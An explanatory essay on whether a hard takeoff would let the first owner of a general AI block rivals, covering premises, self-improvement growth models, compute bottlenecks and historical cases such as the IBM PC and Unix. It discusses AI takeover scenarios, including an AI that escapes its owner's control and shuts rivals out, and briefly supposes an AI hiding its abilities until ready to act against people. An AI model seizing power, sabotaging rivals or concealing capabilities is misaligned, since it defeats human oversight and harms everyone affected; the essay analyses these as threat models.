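# Hard takeoff and whether the first owner of a general AI could block its rivals

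## What the argument claims and what it assumes

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical period, lasting days to months, in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Inventors of important technologies usually lose control of them within a few years, because others copy them or release open-source versions. Some writers on AI argue that a hard takeoff would break this pattern. The first owner of a general AI, meaning a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including AI research, might get so far ahead that it could decide who else got the technology.

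When a computer maker launches a successful machine, competitors can buy one, take it apart, and within two years sell cheaper clones that run the same programs. The maker may stay rich, but it can no longer control who owns a computer. If a project builds an AI that can do AI research, its competitors could also clone it given two years. But the AI would spend those two years improving itself, so by the time anyone had copied the original version, the project would own a far more capable one. It may also have used its lead to shut the cloners down.

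The claim has serious backers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds) will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine. It cites a pitch deck in which the AI developer Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That forecast names specific years, so it can be checked. Others see the same prospect as a reason to slow down. In July 2026, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors called for spreading superintelligence's development over perhaps a decade instead of a single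 year, partly because it could concentrate power in a few companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Once AI does the work of AI research, it improves itself fast.
2. The first owner (the company, state or group that controls the first general AI) starts ahead of everyone else.
3. Its advances do not reach rivals in time to help them.
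4. The resulting gap gives the first owner the means to block rivals, that is, to prevent them from building or getting an equivalent.
5. The first owner keeps control of its system and chooses to use those means.

If self-improvement is slow, general AI looks more like the computer. A year's lead is worth about as much as in any other industry, and rivals can copy the technology while copying still matters. If no one has a head start, the change may be just as drastic, but several owners go through it at the same time and none can dictate to the rest. If the advances leak, the leader pays for research that its followers get cheaply, and the gap closes even when the leader is advancing very fast, provided the followers have the chips to run what they took. If the lead doesn't give the first owner the means to block rivals, its monopoly is temporary. It can refuse to sell its AI, but rivals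 eventually develop their own.

Unlike the other premises, the premise about control can fail without defeating most of the argument. If the owner loses control of its system, it no longer decides anything, but the AI may still shut rivals out. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion on this question. They find that believers in the dominance doctrine and those who expect human extinction largely agree about the pace of progress but disagree about whether the operators stay in control. If the owner keeps control but chooses not to use its power, rivals have general AI only because the owner permits it, and the owner could still block them.

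The argument is demanding because all five premises must hold. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 33% chance. These numbers are only an illustration. Takeoff speed also affects several premises at once, since a faster takeoff reduces both the head start needed and the time for anything to leak.

### Self-improvement, compute and copies

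Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. The system proposes a change to how the next model learns, writes the code, runs the experiment and reads the results. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, gives the usual reason for expecting this loop to beat human research: a developer can run many copies of one AI, each thinking much faster than a person.

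Every research tool feeds back into research a little, so the strength of the feedback matters a great deal. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last, which is too small a gain to cause explosive growth. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10% improvement would speed up the next round by close to 10%. Bostrom calls the point beyond which a system itself does most of the work of improving it "crossover". The premise about speed therefore depends on how soon a project reaches crossover and how fast the system improves afterwards.

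AI research also requires compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Compute comes from chips, and the factories that make chips take time to build, however good the software is. The versions of the argument that predict the fastest takeoff therefore rely on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms alone accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips.

"Leakage" is the escape of advances from a project. Researchers can publish their work or change employers, thieves can copy files, and competitors can acquire part of a system's ability by training their own models on its outputs, which is called distillation. "Diffusion" is the wider spread of a technology from its first owner to others.

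A developer can also share much of its work on purpose by releasing an open-weight model. It publishes the model's trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. This is less than open source in the older sense, since the training data and code may stay private. Someone who downloads the weights can use and adapt the model but cannot necessarily build its successor, and must supply their own chips. These limits hardly matter in an ordinary market, but they matter in a hard takeoff because the successors are what count. This is why so much in Scott Alexander's essay on open AI depends on the speed of takeoff.

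Two measures of a leader's advantage can give very different impressions of its size. The head start is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level. The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at a given moment. If capability doubles every year, a six-month head start makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the same head start makes the leader 64 times as capable.

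### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician Irving John Good supplied the first premise in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good welcomed this prospect on the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His passage on the intelligence explosion describes one machine and an undivided humanity, with no rival projects.

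Rivals became part of the argument in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts ("foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that all help to improve one another. UberTool sells a few minor patents and keeps everything important to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

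Hanson's own test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s as part of a plan to use tools to make better tools. Engelbart had more foresight than almost anyone else in computing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users rather than from one team. Yudkowsky attributed the failure largely to weak "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input.

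Engelbart's story seems compatible with both explanations. A mouse helps an engineer about as much as faster search helps Google, so his team was nowhere near crossover. Its fate is therefore weak evidence about a project that has passed that point. The story does show that seeing the loop early and owning the tools were not enough. The two men also disagreed about how much AI projects would share with one another, which matters for the premise about leakage.

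Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion most of its present vocabulary. He timed takeoff by the clock, from roughly human-level AI to a level of intelligence vastly greater than that of all present humanity combined. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the competing usages, gives his three speeds:

| Bostrom's term | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast | minutes, hours or days |
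| Moderate | months or years |
| Slow | decades or centuries |

He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. A slow takeoff would give governments and other institutions time to react. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, which covers the longest of his fast takeoffs and the shortest of his moderate ones. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades.

Bostrom also coined the term "decisive strategic advantage", which a project has when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He expected that the first project to complete a fast takeoff would gain this advantage, mainly because of the usual lags between competing projects. Whether a technology is sufficient depends on what rivals have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate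 the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an AI that would overwhelm the defences of 2014 might not overwhelm rivals with nearly as good an AI.

### Fast, local and in control

People who discuss takeoff often treat three separate claims as one: that it is fast, that it happens inside one project, and that this project ends up in control. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* combines the first two by defining hard takeoff as an increase in capability that is both abrupt and "local". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, quotes a common summary of the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture that includes all three: a single project builds a single AI, which goes through an intelligence explosion by itself and gains a decisive strategic advantage as a result.

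The claim that AI will advance very quickly is separate from the claim that one project will gain a decisive advantage over the others. Hanson has argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, yet he doubts that any one project would outstrip all the others. In an essay, Kokotajlo considered a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with growth spread over many projects, and gave a chance of at least 30% that one project would still be able to gain a decisive advantage. He later found a serious flaw in one of the essay's key arguments and published a revised version, so that estimate deserves little weight. Even so, a project might gain such an advantage without a hard takeoff if its lead were long enough and well enough guarded.

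A project that starts small can also be fast and far ahead without being in control. In the discussion under KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and a 10,000-fold increase would give it only a modest fraction of world output. A project that began with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredth of the increase to reach the same size. Christiano thought the billion-dollar team was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize anyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

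### Withholding is not blocking

A first owner that refuses to sell, license or publish its system is withholding it. Companies do this all the time with trade secrets, and it takes little more than good security. But a competitor can still invent the same thing independently. Blocking the competitor means preventing that too, which requires the owner to act on other people, for example by taking the chips they need, sabotaging their projects or threatening them.

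Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that any number of people can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Since it is harder to keep rivals from using ideas than machines, an owner who wants to block them would probably have to go after things that only one party can hold.

Amadori and colleagues describe an owner that uses a decisive strategic advantage to stop all other AI programmes, by threat or by war. Such an advantage would certainly be enough, but the owner may not need that much power, since closing a handful of rival projects is a smaller task than ruling the world. Mateusz warns against assuming that superior strength gets results, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The warning is fair, but in those wars the United States was trying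 to decide who governed a country, which is harder than wrecking a data centre. The wars are better evidence that an owner would struggle to keep its rivals down for decades.

Timing matters as well as strength. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between a leading AI that wants to disable all potential rivals and a follower that is preparing a defence. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag plus the follower's defence time. If the defence takes 3 days, the leader almost certainly wins with a lag of 60 days and an attack that takes 6 days, but almost never wins with a lag of 15 days and an attack that takes 30.

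The length of the takeoff does not affect the outcome in the simple model, because both AIs take equally long to go through it. This is surprising for an argument that relies so heavily on speed, but it shouldn't be given too much weight. According to the paper, an AI that is more advanced when it finishes its takeoff would need less time both to attack and to defend, so speed could still matter indirectly. But in the model, a fast takeoff alone doesn't imply that the leader wins, since the outcome also depends on the lag between the two AIs and what each side can do in that time.

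Judging the argument still has to start with the speed of AI progress, because the significance of a six-month lead depends on how much AI improves in six months. The history of earlier technologies then gives some idea of how long first owners keep their advantage, and measurements of today's AI developers show how far apart competitors are and how they catch up. Speed and lag together determine the size of the capability gap. The next questions are what effect open release has, what means an owner would have to block its rivals, and finally whether rivals and governments would let it use those means.

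## Estimating how fast a general AI could improve itself

Growth economists describe research with a simple equation in which progress depends on research effort and on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. If AIs do the research, every improvement in the AI adds to the effort. The equation then gives a way to estimate how fast a takeoff would be.

### The growth equation

Let S stand for the quality of a developer's software. S doubles when the developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when it makes some other improvement that helps its research as much. Suppose AIs do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Then the growth rate of S, written S'/S, is

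S'/S = g · S^k, where k = λ − β

The constant g is the growth rate at the start, when S equals 1. λ measures the return to more research effort. When S doubles, research effort also doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and have to share chips. β measures how much harder new ideas get to find. Each doubling of S uses up some of the easier ones, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Together, these effects make each doubling take 2^−k times as long as the one before.

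Suppose the first doubling takes three months:

| k | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings take | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15% longer | about 5 years | growth keeps slowing |
| 0 | the same | 2.5 years | steady exponential growth |
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | about 17 months | S becomes infinite at about 23 months |

When k is above zero, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The exact solution is S = (1 − kgt)^(−1/k), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kg). When k is below zero, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

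Researchers rarely measure k directly. They estimate the returns to software research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality has doubled for each doubling of total research effort to date. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses this ratio. Since k = β(r − 1), growth accelerates if and only if r is above 1.

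How quickly growth accelerates depends on λ as well as r. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use medians of 1.2 for r and 0.3 for λ with chips fixed. These give a β of 0.25 and a k of only 0.05, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

### How researchers estimate r

Davidson and Houlden start with a study of computer vision by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjust this figure for the ways a software intelligence explosion would differ from past work on computer vision.

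| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | computer vision research | 1.4 |
| Times 2 | efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Times 1.45 | developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Down a quarter | compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Times 9/16 | researchers stop getting bigger machines to invent new methods for | 1.7 |
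| Minus 0.5 | ideas become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure for r depends heavily on judgement. The doubling in the second row is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If everything else stayed the same, a factor of 1.7 would lower r to about 1.0, and 2.5 would raise it to about 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of this size by giving r a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over the research at about 60%.

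In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects the other published estimates and adds his own. The published estimates include work by Erdil and colleagues (2024) on computer chess and two estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which measures research effort by the number of published papers.

| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
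|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of these ranges include values both above and below 1, so the data don't show whether progress would speed up or slow down. The rows also aren't independent, because several use the same few datasets.

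Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that the data are weak, including their own. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in today's language models owe a lot to work on computer vision. Counting staff at AI companies misses the academics whose work those companies use. If academic research grew more slowly than company research, the true r would be higher than the company figures suggest. The underlying model is also a concern, because economists devised it for economies that grow by a few percent a year, whereas research effort in an intelligence explosion would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, when in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

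### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens once a developer can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times as fast as a person, giving research 900 times as much thinking. The AIs duplicate some of each other's work and share a fixed stock of chips, so a simple formula predicts that software progress would be only about 15 times as fast as before. Five AI researchers gave direct estimates that imply a factor of about 10, but their separate estimates for each source of the speed-up imply 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, because weaker AIs would already have made some of the easiest improvements.

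They ran the model many times with different values for the initial speed-up, r, λ and the ultimate limit on software quality. The results give the chance of compressing several years of AI progress into a short period:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

"Progress" here includes gains from both chips and software. The model assumes that each contributed half of recent progress, so fitting three years of progress into one year takes six years' worth of software gains. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The simulation starts with AIs that match human researchers, so another step of that size would take them well beyond people in many fields. By the table's figures, a hard takeoff of four months or less has about a 40% chance if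 that step counts as "far beyond human ability", and about a 10% chance if the threshold is ten years of progress.

These chances apply only after AI has taken over all the research, and only if the developer never pauses to check that its systems are safe or legal. But the simulation holds the number of chips constant, and more chips would make progress faster. The forecast is more cautious than some others. By Davidson and Houlden's own rough comparison, it gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. They rule out 30 years of progress in one year unless some radically new approach appears.

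To separate the effect of AI improving itself from that of the initial speed-up, we can assume that progress jumps to a new pace and stays there. The simulation treats every doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely. Making three years of progress in one year would then require an initial speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance. The simulation gives almost the same probability, so the feedback loop makes little difference on balance over a whole year. Making three years of progress in four months would require an initial speed-up of at least 18, which has a 21% chance, but the simulation gives about twice that. A takeoff that finishes within months therefore depends much more on r than one that takes a year.

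### Waiting for chips and for people

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If careful design can make up for running fewer experiments, thinking and compute are substitutes, and more AI researchers will speed up progress even on a fixed stock of chips. But if every promising idea needs a large test before anyone can rely on it, they are complements, and most of the new researchers would be waiting for compute.

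In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out that if thinking and compute are substitutes, a software intelligence explosion happens when λ exceeds β, as in the equation above. If they are complements, the fixed stock of chips caps useful research effort, however many AIs take part. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which means a negative β. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

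To find out which case applies, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek split their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where any value above 1 means staff and computing are substitutes.

But frontier models also became much larger, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. When Whitfill and Wu counted frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements.

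The same data therefore support opposite conclusions. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed much.

Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which a limited supply of chips slows research but doesn't stop it. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what goes into AI research. If compute stops growing, their estimates of r fall by two-thirds, which puts all of them below 1. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63.

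Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for the same reason. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as a frontier training run. Developers can't run many more of these than they could a few years ago, because training runs have grown along with the supply of compute. Past progress therefore didn't depend on running ever more of them. Using the larger cut in their calculation would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.5. The substitution is rough because the two papers measure research effort differently, but it changes the answer more than most of the other disagreements about r do.

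An experiment could help settle how much AI research depends on compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many improvements they find. So far, the argument rests on historical spending and researchers' guesses. Some researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If they are right, losing most of their chips would slow researchers down but come nowhere near stopping them.

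People could hold research back too. In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, only some of which AI can do. An explosion requires AIs to keep taking over tasks that previously only people could do, and to keep needing less computing power to run, so that a fixed stock of chips supports more and more of them. If AIs became more efficient but couldn't take over the remaining tasks, research would have to wait for people to do them. The developer would have to spread the same chips over more work if AIs took over more tasks without becoming more efficient.

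Each requirement has its own version of r. Tadepalli's estimate for cheaper AI is 1.07, because efficiency has recently grown slightly faster than research staff. His estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45. It relies on data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, on the longest tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. The length of the longest tasks has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still requires people. This assumes that only length makes a task hard for AI. If judging which ideas are worth pursuing is hard for some other reason, the 3.45 estimate is too high.

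In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, both figures were above 1, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion less likely. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

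### A jump or a smooth rise?

All of these models extend past trends, so they would not predict a sudden leap. Yudkowsky has given several reasons to expect one, and Christiano has made the best-known case for smooth progress. Scott Alexander summarises much of their debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

One reason is spare hardware. An AI running on a few machines might suddenly get hold of many more, for instance by taking over computers on the internet. This worry made most sense when people imagined a small team discovering general AI on modest equipment. Today's leading developers already train their models on enormous clusters, but when training ends, the same chips are free to run the finished model. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a cluster doing 10^21 operations a second could run the equivalent of a million people, assuming the AI needs as much computation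 as a human brain. Their simulation already allows for this, since it begins with 900 times as much thinking. So a one-time jump of this kind is plausible.

Yudkowsky also thinks a single insight could produce a large jump in capability. The Wright brothers didn't succeed by putting larger wings on an earlier failed aeroplane, and the Hiroshima bomb wasn't a bigger conventional bomb. His favourite example is human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled in the step from monkeys to chimpanzees and again in the step from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships.

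Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability. A chimpanzee gained little from being slightly better at designing tools, so easy improvements could go unmade for a very long time. AI companies want useful systems and would make such improvements as soon as they found them. This convinced Alexander that the example shouldn't carry much weight. The reply is good, but it shows only that developers will look for a decisive insight, and they could still find one suddenly.

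Yudkowsky's third reason concerns an AI good enough to do AI theory. Computer chips used to double in density about every year and a half, and he asked whether that would still be true if the engineers thought a million times as fast as people. At that speed, all the thinking done between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing would take 21 hours. Dividing a year and a half by a million gives a doubling time of less than ten minutes, but Alexander notes that other inputs would hold the engineers up long before they reached that pace. The example shows that human timetables aren't fixed, but it can't be used to estimate how long a factory or a training run would take.

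Christiano agrees that AI research by AI will lead to runaway growth, but he argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it becomes great at it. People usually build a slightly worse version of an invention first, and a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already be very useful. He therefore expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

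Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would give this warning. Governments may take years to approve products such as self-driving cars, however well they work, and an AI that planned to act against people would have a reason to hide its abilities until it was ready. Smooth progress could also come as a shock. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year, so k in the equation would stay at zero. Its rise from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, but its later rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

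The stage Christiano predicted, in which AI is mediocre at AI research, has clearly arrived. AI now does a good deal of this research without setting off an intelligence explosion. This counts against the idea that AI would go from useless to superhuman at research almost overnight, but it doesn't show how fast the later stages will be. Christiano's own forecast, that world output will double in a single year, would still mean very fast growth.

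### AI research by AI in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research its AI model Claude leads. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. By its own account, Claude led less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings for individual tasks. Detailed results could replace Tadepalli's guess that longer tasks are simply harder ones.

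In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still decide what to work on.

Neither announcement includes a value for r. AI might lead a quarter of the work but speed up the whole by much less than that share suggests, because the rest still has to wait for people or chips. Measuring the feedback loop requires knowing how much a better model speeds up research and how much that research then improves the next model.

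Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. They calculate that progress would start to accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", but appear to be getting stronger.

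The loop would therefore have about 60% of the strength it needs. This rough calculation depends on how accurately engineers judge their own speed-up. An engineer who finishes a piece of code twice as fast hasn't necessarily doubled the pace of research, especially if the next step is a long experiment. Still, the estimate is a better guide to the present than the Forethought simulation, which begins only after AI has taken over all the research. The two are compatible, because a loop that is too weak while people do much of the work could become strong enough once AI does all of it.

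Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI could rapidly get better at improving AI software without improving as much at other valuable work. To use its lead against rivals, a first owner would need abilities in areas such as cyberattack, manufacturing or military planning, and a steep rise in research benchmark scores wouldn't guarantee those.

### Common errors

Fast progress on benchmarks can come from developers using more compute and staff, though people often treat it as evidence that AI has begun to accelerate itself. Since ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's staff has more than doubled each year, and its spending on compute has grown even faster. Tadepalli attributes more than half of the growth in METR's task lengths to compute. The doubling time of those lengths has also shortened, from 196 days over the whole period since 2019 to 131 days since 2023. Progress did accelerate, but companies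 were adding chips and people at the same time, so this doesn't show that k is above zero. Showing that would require the growth rate to rise with chips and human staff held constant.

Self-acceleration that has already begun is just as easy to miss. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a feedback loop can start amplifying itself before anyone sees progress speed up. The median values from the Forethought model make k equal to 0.05. If software now doubles every three months, ten doublings would take more than two years and shorten the doubling time only to about two months. An observer with noisy data could easily overlook a change that small, even though the same equation reaches infinity a few years later.

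That infinity appears because the equation contains nothing that could stop growth, so it isn't a forecast. Without a limit on software quality, the median Forethought simulation would reach infinity about 11 months after AI took over the research. Davidson and Houlden add a limit and assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on. They put the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. Much of that range is guesswork based on how efficiently the human brain learns and how much better a machine might do.

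Software could still improve dramatically within a year if r is below 1. Suppose AI takes over the research and makes software progress eight times as fast, but r is only 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 5% longer than the last. If the first takes 11 days, the developer still gets about 19 doublings in the first year. Those doublings would have taken almost five years at the pace of recent years.

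## How earlier technologies escaped their first owners

How much a fast takeoff helps the first owner depends on how long rivals take to copy the owner's technology. Rivals have taken from ten months to more than ten years to copy earlier technologies. IBM lost control of the personal computer, AT&T lost control of Unix, and the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb, though all three tried to prevent it.

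### The IBM PC

IBM launched its Personal Computer in August 1981. The company normally built computers from its own parts, but it wanted to enter this market within about a year, so it bought most of the parts from other firms. The processor was an Intel chip that anyone could order. The operating system came from Microsoft, which kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. IBM also published a manual with the circuit diagrams, because it wanted other firms to make add-on cards and software.

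Competitors couldn't buy the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program stored on a chip. It started the computer and passed instructions between other programs and the keyboard, screen and disks. Many popular programs would crash on a computer without the BIOS or an equivalent. IBM printed the whole BIOS in its manual, but copyright made it illegal to reuse the code.

Copyright protects the text of a program and leaves others free to write a different program that does the same job. To show that they had done this, clone makers used a "clean room" procedure:

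1. One group of engineers studied IBM's BIOS and described what each function did, including which values went in and what happened as a result.
2. Lawyers checked that the description contained none of IBM's code.
3. Programmers who had never read IBM's code wrote a new BIOS from the description.
4. The company ran existing software on the new BIOS. If a program failed, the engineers corrected the description and the programmers tried again.

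IBM had printed its BIOS code in a manual, which made writing an independent version slightly harder, since anyone who had read the code couldn't take part. But Columbia Data Products was selling a clone by June 1982, ten months after IBM launched its PC. Compaq announced one in November and sold about $111 million worth in 1983, its first year in the market. In 1984, Phoenix Technologies began licensing a clean-room BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one, and from then on a clone maker could buy every part. IBM sued companies that had copied its code, and they settled, but it had no such case against a BIOS written independently.

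Clone makers soon overtook IBM. In September 1986, Compaq launched a PC with Intel's new 386 processor, seven months before IBM announced one. IBM tried to regain control in April 1987 with a new range, the PS/2, whose expansion slots were faster than the old ones but didn't accept existing cards. IBM held patents on the new design and asked other manufacturers for royalties of up to 5% of sales, plus payments for the clones they had already sold. Most refused. In September 1988, nine manufacturers led by Compaq announced an improved slot that still accepted the old cards, while most customers kept buying ordinary clones.

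The PS/2 failed because the old standard was still good enough. An owner can regain control with a new generation of its product if that generation is so much better that nobody wants the old one, but the PS/2 wasn't that much better. The argument about hard takeoff amounts to a claim that the next generation of AI would be so much better that nobody would want the old one.

Intel came closer to this than IBM did. It had licensed earlier processors to a competitor, AMD, but refused to share the design of the 386, which it launched in October 1985. AMD had to work out the design for itself and didn't start selling its copy until March 1991, almost two years after Intel had introduced the 386's successor. AMD's chip sold well anyway, because many buyers didn't need the latest processor.

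### Unix

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing the operating system Unix in 1969 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. A 1956 antitrust settlement barred AT&T from the computer business, so it licensed Unix and its source code to universities for small fees and offered no support. Students learned how the system worked, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, extended it so much that they were soon distributing their own version, BSD.

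After the break-up of its telephone monopoly in 1984, AT&T was free to sell software and began to treat Unix as a product, with higher fees and stricter licences. By then many programmers knew the system well. One of them, Richard Stallman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had announced in September 1983 that he would write a free, Unix-compatible system called GNU. Unix consists of many small programs, so Stallman and his volunteers could replace them one at a time and test each replacement on an ordinary Unix machine. In 1989 he published a licence that let anyone use, change and share the code, provided they passed on the source code and the same freedoms with any version they distributed. This stopped companies from making the free system private.

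In 1991, GNU still lacked a working kernel, the core program that divides processor time and memory among other programs. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one called Linux for his own PC and released it that September. The first version was only about 10,000 lines long. Torvalds didn't need AT&T's code because manuals and published standards described what a Unix kernel had to do.

In 1992, AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories sued a company selling BSD, and later the University of California, which had developed BSD, claiming that they had used its code and trade secrets. In 1993 a judge refused to stop the sales, partly because AT&T had distributed an early version of Unix without copyright notices and had probably lost its copyright in it. The parties settled in early 1994, and the university removed three of about 18,000 files and added copyright notices to some others.

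The lawsuit made companies wary of BSD for nearly two years, and Linux benefited. Torvalds has said he probably wouldn't have written his kernel if a free BSD for the PC had been available. By November 2017, all 500 machines on the main list of the world's fastest supercomputers ran Linux.

Cloning Unix took much longer than cloning the PC. Eight years passed between Stallman's announcement and the first version of Linux, and Linux took several more years to become a serious rival to commercial Unix. The delay helped AT&T little, because Unix changed so slowly that a copy of roughly the same system was still worth having a decade later.

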